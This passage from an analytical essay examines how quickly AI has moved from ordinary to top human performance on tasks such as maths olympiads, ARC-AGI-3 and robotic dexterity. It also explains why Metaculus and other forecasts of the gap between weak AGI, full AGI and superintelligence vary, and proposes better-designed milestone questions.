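| 2026 | 42 | 7 of 666 students had perfect scores |

Google DeepMind's systems earned the 2024 score, which Scientific American compared with the students' results. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 the next year. RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, and the phone maker Huawei announced the perfect scores in July 2026. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an investor tried the same problems on four other leading models and reported that they all got full marks. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one company's special preparation.

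AI therefore went from the top tenth of contestants to a tie for first place in two years. Its progress under contest conditions was probably even faster, because the 2024 systems took two to three days, far longer than the students had. But AI was already far above ordinary human performance at the start of this period. Each country sends six elite students, and only the top half of contestants get medals (Google DeepMind, 2025), so even a mid-ranked contestant is far better at mathematics than a typical adult.

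The Olympiad also tests skill well below that of the best mathematicians. A month before the perfect Olympiad scores, the best AI solved 6 of 10 problems in a test of research-level mathematics. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes this result as short of top human expertise. That gap also closed quickly. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 28 months after the Olympiad silver medal.

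Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar games, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The models started far below ordinary people and the test has no room above a complete solution, so these scores don't measure the time from ordinary to best human performance. They do show that an ability can go from almost absent to roughly human within eight months, at least when developers have a public test to aim at.

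### Hands

Progress in physical dexterity has been much slower. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first serious attempt to 1972, when Waseda University in Japan built WABOT-1, a humanoid robot that could grip objects and took about 45 seconds per step. The paper could not give a date for robots reaching even beginner level in general dexterity.

The robot WABOT-2 played an electronic keyboard in 1984, and an OpenAI robot hand later solved a Rubik's cube, but each success covered only a small part of what human hands do. AI Impacts cites roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that twenty years of work on grasping and manipulation had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level.

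That estimate is old, and robots improved a great deal during 2026, but they still failed at most household tasks in Stanford's index that spring. More than fifty years after WABOT-1, robots probably haven't reached ordinary human dexterity, so nobody can yet say how long they will take to get from there to the best human level.

### Whether crossings are getting faster

AI took decades to make this passage in the old board games and two or three years for images and the Olympiad, but part of that difference comes from comparing different starting levels. The Olympiad record starts with the top tenth of an elite field, so it should be compared with the later part of AI's progress in chess, which took 9 to 16 years at a steady pace. On that comparison, AI is still faster now, but by a factor of about five or eight rather than twenty-five.

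AI improved nearly as fast in an older case, the quiz show Jeopardy. IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011, two or three years after AI had reached the level of the weaker champions. AI Impacts guesses that going from beginner level to beating Jennings would have taken at least a decade. Fast progress from weaker champions to the best is therefore not entirely new, although one quiz show is weak evidence.

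Lists of finished crossings also make recent ones look faster, because they leave out those still under way. If AI reached ordinary human performance on a task in 2022, a list made in 2026 can include that task only if AI matched the best humans within four years. This bias could be large, and correcting it would require choosing the tasks before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Tasks with good performance records also tend to suit AI. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, and Olympiad problems have solutions that a grader can check. Managing a team or comforting a patient is harder to score, so AI has less to practice on and researchers have less to measure. The record therefore probably overstates how quickly AI improves across all tasks. Still, AI took decades to go from ordinary to best human performance in chess and Go, which had clear rules and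 reliable scoring from the beginning.

Computing power probably explains much of the apparent acceleration. Early chess programmers had to wait for faster machines, whereas a company can now put a huge amount of computing power into a new task within months. This is a good reason to think some of the acceleration is real and, for tasks that software can practice, to give recent cases more weight than old ones. The reason is much weaker for robots, which also need new hardware.

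### From single tasks to general intelligence

AI Impacts collected these histories partly to test an argument about general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. Others inferred that AI would cross it very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found the argument hard to reconcile with the data, because computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to genius level in one field after another. Yudkowsky has since accepted that AI is taking longer to cross the gap than he expected.

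The argument for a fast transition is that human brains are nearly identical in design, which suggests that a small design improvement could turn a mediocre mind into a brilliant one. AI Impacts replies that people may differ because they carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the working machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to best human performance, and the large differences between people are weak evidence that it will do so slowly.

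The game histories may overstate how long AI would take to cross the human range of general intelligence. Much of the gap between a beginner and a chess champion comes from years of practice. General intelligence probably depends less on training, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so its human range could be narrower.

Even exact durations for every task wouldn't give the general interval directly, because milestones like Legg's depend on the last task to reach each level. The interval can't be longer than the crossing time of the last task to reach best human level, because that task must already have reached ordinary level when the interval begins. It also can't be shorter than the crossing time of the last task to reach ordinary level.

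AI had reached at least beginner level on all five tasks in the first table by 2012 and roughly the top human level on all of them by 2018. The interval for the whole list is therefore six years, although four of the five tasks individually took about 20 years or more. If the list included household work, there would be no interval to measure yet, because AI has not reached beginner level at it.

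No single program could do all five tasks in 2018, so this was not a general system. But the example shows that the decades AI took to go from ordinary to best human performance in chess and Go don't rule out the three to six years that Legg expects between minimal and full AGI. These cases don't support his forecast much either, because it depends mainly on the abilities that AI acquires last, for which there is no record.

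AI Impacts adds that the time AI took to pass from ordinary to best human performance on past tasks is a poorer guide if AI begins to improve itself, as it does in the AI Futures Project's models. Human researchers drove nearly all the progress on those past tasks. Automated researchers might shorten the transitions that depend on better software, but they would first have to reach a high level at research. AI has not yet passed from ordinary to best human performance at research, so there is no completed transition to measure.

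## Why the interval between weak and full AGI changes so much

Forecasts of the time between a lower AI milestone and a higher one range from about a year to 69 years. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from how the milestones are defined. The table compares five pairs of milestones.

| Milestones | Tasks | Compared with | Physical work | One system | Who decides | Interval |
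| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weak AGI to full AGI | All of four tests, then all of four others | College-educated people, then anyone who can pass | For full AGI only | For both | Developers or a panel | 38 months |
| Metaculus, weak AGI to superintelligence | All of four tests, then every human task | College-educated people, then the best of 2021 | For superintelligence only | For weak AGI only | Developers or a panel, then media and historians | 28 months |
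| Legg, minimal AGI to full AGI | Ordinary cognitive tasks, then all human cognition | Typical people, then the most exceptional | No | For both | A team of testers, then unspecified | 3 to 6 years |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Coding, then nearly all cognitive work | A company's engineers, then top experts | No | Unspecified | The company, then unspecified | At most about 15 months |
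| Survey of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence to full automation of labor | Every task, then every occupation | Human workers | For both | No | Nobody | 69 years |

The 69 years is a poor guide to AI progress, because it comes mostly from how respondents understood the two questions.

Of the other four pairs of definitions, only Legg's covers the same subject, human cognition, at a higher level. The other three also change the subject. For example, the AI Futures Project goes from coding to nearly all cognitive work, and Metaculus goes from playing an Atari game to assembling a model car. A forecaster then has to estimate both how fast AI will improve and how much later it will manage a different kind of task.

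The interval can also change a lot while the definitions stay almost the same. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, an early post on LessWrong, subtracted the weak AGI median from the full AGI median and got 57 months. The table below repeats the subtraction for later dates, and its last column gives the separate Metaculus forecast for superintelligence.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Full AGI | Difference, in months | Weak AGI to superintelligence, in months |
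| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong post (undated) | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 26 |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | 74 | – |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 33 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 | – |
| Late July or late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28 |

The interval shrank by 18 months between the last two rows because the full AGI median moved 27 months earlier and the weak AGI median moved only about 10. In October 2025 it shrank by six months in under three weeks, so subtracting medians from different days can be misleading. By December 2026 the full AGI median on Metaculus was 15 April 2030, but subtracting the older weak AGI date from it wouldn't give a reliable interval.

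### The latest test sets the date

Weak AGI on Metaculus requires one system to pass all four tests, so it can't arrive before AI passes the last of them. The same is true of full AGI. If W₁ to W₄ are the dates on which AI can first pass each weak AGI test, F₁ to F₄ are the dates for full AGI, and later systems keep the abilities of earlier ones, then

interval = max(F₁, F₂, F₃, F₄) − max(W₁, W₂, W₃, W₄)

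Suppose AI passes the four weak AGI tests in 2023 (Winograd), 2024 (SAT), 2026 (the Atari game) and 2027 (the Turing test), and the four full AGI tests in 2024 (the multiple-choice exam), 2025 (programming), 2028 (the harder Turing test) and 2032 (the robot). These dates are invented for illustration. Only the last date in each set affects the interval, which here is the five years from 2027 to 2032.

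| Change | Weak AGI | Full AGI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| Full AGI doesn't require the robot | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Weak AGI requires the robot too | 2032 | 2032 | 0 |
| Lenient judges let AI pass the weak Turing test in 2024 | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| AI passes the programming test in 2028 instead of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |

AI improves at the same pace in the first four rows, yet the interval ranges from zero to six years. In the last row, AI takes three years longer to learn programming, but the interval doesn't change.

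The row with lenient judges also shows that easing one criterion brings the AGI date forward only until another criterion becomes the last to be met. The weak Turing test is passed three years earlier, but weak AGI arrives only one year earlier because the Atari game is now the last test passed. Removing the robot test has a larger effect because the next-latest full AGI test is passed four years before it.

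Adding the same test to both definitions cannot lengthen the interval, as long as weak AGI comes first. If AI passes the extra test before weak AGI would have arrived, neither date changes. If it passes between the two milestones, only weak AGI is delayed, so the interval shrinks. If it passes after both would have arrived, they arrive together. A demanding requirement such as a robot therefore lengthens the interval when only full AGI includes it and shortens it when both milestones do.

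The real forecasts give a rough idea of how much the robot requirement lengthens the interval. In October 2025, a separate Metaculus question on a long, adversarial Turing test had a median of May 2029. If that test had set the date of full AGI, the interval after weak AGI would have been about 21 months instead of 74. This comparison probably overstates the effect, since different people answered the questions and forecasters may have had other reasons to expect full AGI late. But even if the robot requirement accounted for only half of the difference, it would add more than two years.

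On Metaculus, full AGI could arrive before weak AGI. Only the weak AGI criteria include a video game, so a system could meet all the full AGI criteria before anyone has shown that AI can explore Montezuma's Revenge within the time limit. The interval would then be negative. The pair of questions is flawed in allowing this, but it is unlikely to happen, because a developer with such a system could probably meet the missing criterion in a few days by running the game.

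### Tests that arrive together or separately

The invented example gives every test a known date, whereas forecasters have only probabilities. Suppose each of four tests has a 50% chance of being within AI's reach by 2030. If the four are independent, the chance that AI can pass all of them by then is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

When AI has a 50% chance of being able to pass each of four tests by a given date, the chance that it can pass all four by then depends on how closely the tests are linked. If they depend entirely on the same advance, AI will be able to pass either all four or none, so the chance is also 50%. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. If the dates when AI can first pass each test follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 20%.

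A forecaster who estimates a median date for each test and reports the latest one will usually give too early a date for the whole list. With four independent tests, the chance that all have been passed reaches 50% only when the chance for each reaches 84%. If each test has a median of 2030 and a standard deviation of three years, that happens in about 2033.

The interval can change because the two lists needn't shift by the same amount. Suppose weak AGI still requires passing two tests, each with a median date of 2028 and a standard deviation of two years. Full AGI requires passing two others, each with a median of 2032 and a standard deviation of five years. If the tests in each list are passed at the same time, the median dates for weak and full AGI are 2028 and 2032, four years apart. If the dates are independent, weak AGI moves about 1.1 years later and full AGI 2.7 years later, so the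 interval grows to 5.6 years even though the criteria and the forecasts for each test are unchanged.

It is unclear how closely the full AGI tests are linked. A convincing two-hour conversation and a robot hand that can drive tiny screws depend on largely different research, and the robot also needs hardware. But AI that can do research might speed up both. A forecaster who comes to believe this has reason to bring forward the date for the robot test and to treat the tests as more closely linked, and both changes shorten the interval. This could partly explain why forecasts for full AGI moved so much more than those for weak AGI during 2026, but the medians alone can't confirm it.

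### How a stricter success rate delays a milestone

Two milestones can cover the same tasks and still be reached more than a year apart if one requires greater reliability. Forecasters can estimate this delay for software tasks using METR's 50% and 80% time horizons.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects the two horizons:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

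Here h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour. The ratio is roughly 11, which implies a β of about 0.58.

A milestone that requires 80% success on 12-hour tasks is therefore not met until the 80% horizon grows elevenfold, which takes log₂(11), or about 3.5, doublings. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon doubles every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and every 196.5 days over the whole record. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. The table shows the delay after a model first reaches 50% on tasks of a given length.

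| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Delay at 131 days per doubling | Delay at 196.5 days per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.5 | 15 months | 22 months |
| 90% | 5.5 | 24 months | 35 months |
| 99% | 11.5 | 49 months | 74 months |

If weak AGI required 50% success on these tasks and full AGI required 80%, the interval would be about 15 months at the recent pace. It would be zero if weak AGI also required 80%.

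The 99% row is only an illustration. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The formula puts Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 15 seconds, but this is an extrapolation far from the data. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An increase from 15 seconds to 12 hours includes this easier range, so four years is probably too long. The 80% row is less affected because its increase, from one hour to 12, starts above that range.

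The shape of the curve is a bigger problem for the 80% row. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and those failures make METR's fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% and 80% horizons apart. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The ratio between them fell to about 4, or roughly two doublings, which would cut the delay from 15 months to about 9.

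Errors in the measured task lengths matter less for the interval between two milestones than for the date of either one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. But the error would move the 50% and 80% milestones in the same direction, so most of the shift would cancel out of the interval between them.

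These figures come from a model that is no longer among the best. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the newest models don't provide a better ratio. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the 15 months doesn't apply to the model car task, where a robot's reliability depends on its hands as well as its software.

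The interval also depends on how a definition treats repeated attempts. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of around that length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, never passed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 would get credit for up to two-thirds of these tasks if a milestone required only one success, but about one-third if it required success every time. More attempts wouldn't help with the tasks it never passed, so accepting a single demonstration, as Metaculus does for the car, makes a milestone easier to reach only if the system can already do the task some of the time.

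### Superintelligence ten months before full AGI

In the latest Metaculus listing with all three forecasts, the median dates are January 2030 for superintelligence and November 2030 for full AGI. Taken literally, that order is wrong, because a superintelligence must also be able to build the model car required for full AGI.

Forecasts like these have been inconsistent for years. A reader quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* noticed that Metaculus forecasts implied 11 years between weak and full AGI but only about 10 months between the first AGI and superintelligence. The LessWrong post compared intervals of 57 months and 25.8 months.

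The 25.8-month interval ends when AI can match the best humans of 2021 at every task. The post mistakenly treats it as ending when a system passes the four full AGI tests. Correcting this mistake makes the conflict with the 57-month figure worse. The two figures should be roughly equal if both intervals ended at full AGI, but superintelligence is harder to achieve, so the 25.8-month interval should be the longer one.

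Metaculus forecasters earn scores for accuracy and can't profit from the inconsistency by buying one forecast and selling another. One reply to the post suggested that there were too few motivated traders to remove it, but Metaculus isn't a market. Someone who notices the inconsistency can correct only their own forecasts, among more than a thousand others.

Another reply suggested that different people had answered the questions. In the latest listing, about 1,800 people had forecast weak AGI and 1,900 full AGI, but only 357 had forecast the interval to superintelligence. At least four in five of the weak AGI forecasters therefore did not forecast the interval. People who choose to forecast superintelligence may expect faster progress than the rest. If those 357 expected full AGI in 2029, their forecasts could be consistent with one another. The inconsistent forecasts for the superintelligent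 oracle also suggest that the mix of forecasters matters.

Old forecasts could also explain the clash. If the listing dates from late October 2026, a quarter of the probability for weak AGI was on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. If the probability between the old median and the upper quartile is spread evenly, removing that quarter would move the weak AGI median to about October 2028. Adding 28 months would then put superintelligence in February 2031, after full AGI. The full AGI median would hardly change, because its lower quartile was in March 2028.

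That would be enough to remove the clash, but only if the listing dates from October and nobody chose those past dates deliberately.

The different rules on sub-agents are a weaker explanation. A superintelligence may rely on sub-agents, while full AGI has to be what Manifold's copy of the criteria calls a "single unified software system". An AI could therefore qualify as a superintelligence by designing a separate program to build the car, yet not qualify as full AGI. This makes the order logically possible, but it could hardly explain a gap of ten months. An AI that matched the best human AI designers, and could learn or invent any human ability within a week, should soon be able to produce a unified system that passes the four tests. Buying the kit and filming the robot would take more time, but not ten months.

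### Why medians don't subtract

Even if the same people answered all three questions on the same day, and each of them was consistent, the medians could still appear to clash. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | Weak AGI | Full AGI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast throughout | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Robots are slow | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| Everything is late | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
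| Median of the column | 2028 | 2036 | 2 years |
| Average of the column | 2030 | 2033.7 | 3.7 years |

The median dates are eight years apart because both come from the future in which robots are slow. In the other two futures, full AGI follows weak AGI within two years, so the median interval is two years.

The difference between the average dates does equal the average interval, as the last row shows, but averages are of little use here because the forecasts have long upper tails. Nobody forecast the 38 months between the two Metaculus medians, and the typical forecaster could expect a considerably shorter or longer interval.

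Adding medians causes the same problem. In the latest listing, the median wait until weak AGI and the median interval after it add up to 39 months. If each has three equally likely values and the two are independent, the median total would be 45 months, which would explain six of the ten months of discrepancy. But if people who expect weak AGI late also expect a slow transition to superintelligence, the median total would be 39 months again. The correction therefore depends on how the two forecasts are related, which we can't tell from the medians.

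The same calculation explains only part of the larger clash of October 2025. At the end of that month, the medians put superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before full AGI. According to the listing for the question by casens, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for the time until weak AGI were 5, 23 and 67 months. For the interval from weak AGI to superintelligence, they were 9, 33 and 135 months. The two medians add up to 56 months, but if the periods are treated as independent, the median of their total is 76 months. That moves superintelligence to early 2032, still more than a year before full AGI.

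The ten-month clash is weak evidence that forecasters are confused, because either old forecasts or the arithmetic of medians could explain most of it. The three-year clash is better evidence. It probably arose because a different group of forecasters answered, or because many forecasters had a less demanding idea of superintelligence than the written definition.

### How to write a better pair of questions

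After some commentators described Claude Opus 4.5 as basically AGI, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence rejected the claim and called for clearer milestones. For anyone interested in the interval, it isn't enough to make each milestone clear by itself. The two also have to test the same abilities, so that the time between them measures improvement and not a change of subject. A pair of questions might look like this:

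| Ability | Lower milestone | Higher milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Fools half of a panel of informed judges for 25 minutes | Fools half of the same panel for two hours |
| Programming | Completes 80% of tasks that take an expert a day | Completes 80% of tasks that take an expert a month |
| Assembly | Builds a flat-pack shelf in 8 of 10 attempts | Builds the model Ferrari in 8 of 10 attempts |

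Both milestones should have the same rules on cost, tools, practice and whether a single system has to do everything. Any system that reaches the higher milestone should also count as having reached the lower one. The interval then can't be negative, and a requirement to play an old video game can't keep the lower question open after the higher milestone is reached.

The same people should forecast both milestones, and the site should ask each of them for a range of dates for the lower milestone and a range of months from there to the higher one. It would help to ask for the months twice, once assuming the lower milestone arrives before 2030 and once assuming it arrives later. A forecaster may well expect a shorter interval if the lower milestone is late, because robots will have had more time to catch up. The site could then work out each person's dates for the higher milestone and combine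 those, without adding or subtracting medians.

Somebody also has to pay for regular tests. If a panel tests the leading systems only once a year, a true interval of four months will be recorded as either zero or a full year. Testing every three months seems frequent enough for an interval that forecasters expect to last two or three years.

The date for a list like this still depends on the last ability achieved, so the organizers should publish a date for each ability as well as for the whole list. If AI reached the higher level in conversation and programming by 2029 but couldn't build the car until 2034, readers could see that robotics had caused the delay. Requiring only two of the three abilities would reduce the influence of any single item, but a system that can't do useful manual work could then count as reaching the higher milestone.

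Forecasters would still have to choose how far apart to set the two levels. Raising the higher programming level from one-month tasks to one-year tasks makes the tasks 12 times longer, which requires about 3.6 more doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that change alone would add 15 months to the programming interval.
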